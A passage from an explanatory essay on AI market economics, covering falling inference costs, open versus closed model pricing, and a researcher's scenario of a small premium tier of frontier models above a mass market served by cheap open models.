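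A longer record suggests a pace between these extremes. Mozilla reports that the price of the cheapest GPT-4-class model fell about 60-fold in 45 months, or roughly threefold a year. At that rate, the workload would cost about $17,000 after ten years. On any of these paths, work that only a few organisations can afford today becomes far more affordable.

Lower computing costs also may not lead to lower prices, since a seller can keep the savings. DeepSeek more than doubled its output price in August 2026, the first list-price increase Mozilla recorded for an open model. Open weights limit such increases because any other company can host the same model and charge little more than the cost of the chips. Users of a closed model depend on its owner to pass on the savings and keep the model on sale.

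Genewein and colleagues give two reasons costs could stay high. Much useful work might need newer models that use far more compute, and developers might use new computing capacity for research instead of serving customers. Lower costs also don't make a model more capable, so an open model that fails at cancer treatment decisions today will still fail at them when each answer costs a hundredth of a cent.

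### A small premium market above a mass market

Matsuoka, a supercomputing researcher in Japan, describes how the AI market might come to resemble the car market by 2030, with a luxury tier and a mass tier. Closed frontier models would remain better and could remain profitable, but only a minority of customers would pay for them, for work such as new science or high-stakes decisions in regulated industries. Open models would handle routine programming, drafting and searching.

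The scenario rests first on a widening gap between the cost of training a frontier model and the cost of matching the previous frontier. Matsuoka starts with $1.5 billion for a frontier training run in 2026. The compute for such a run grows 2.5-fold a year while the cost of each operation falls by 25% a year, so the total cost grows by a factor of 2.5 × 0.75 = 1.875 a year and reaches about $18 billion after four years. If a shortage of memory chips persists and the cost of an operation falls by only 10% a year, the total reaches $38 billion. Meanwhile, the cost of matching the previous frontier falls towards $5 million, which is thousands of times less than the cost of a new frontier run.

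That last figure is the most fragile because it depends on developers being able to start from a strong open model that somebody else paid to train, and to keep learning from the outputs of better models. If the companies behind the best open models stopped releasing them, newcomers would have to pay for the expensive initial training themselves.

The scenario also assumes that most work doesn't need frontier models. Matsuoka thinks 10% to 20% of tokens could plausibly sell at premium prices. Ramp's data fit a market with a small group of heavy buyers. In July 2026 the top 1% of businesses spent about $8,000 per employee a month on AI, while the median business spent about $12. Fortune (2026) reports that this top 1% accounts for about 80% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's revenue from businesses.

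Finally, premium prices have to hold. If customers use software that sends each request to the cheapest adequate model, sellers of the best models may have to cut their prices too. That had not happened by late May 2026, when output from Anthropic's Opus models cost more than a hundred times as much as output from DeepSeek V4 Flash. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced price cuts. Matsuoka estimates an 18% chance that premium prices hold and the models themselves become a commodity, and a 25% chance of a crash in which demand falls short of expectations or cheap models push premium prices down. These are one researcher's judgements, and the estimate for a crash ranged from 15% to 30% over five revisions.

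Developments since July support the division into two tiers better than the claim that open models will fill the lower one. Closed developers have approached the mass tier's costs by selling cheap models of their own, although Matsuoka wrote that the luxury tier could not do this. They can distil these models from their best ones, which their terms of service generally forbid competitors to do. The strongest open models are also no longer especially cheap. Running Artificial Analysis's full set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, compared with $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 for the older open model GLM-5.2.

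A nearby ceiling would threaten the premium tier too, because buyers would have little reason to pay extra once open models had caught up.
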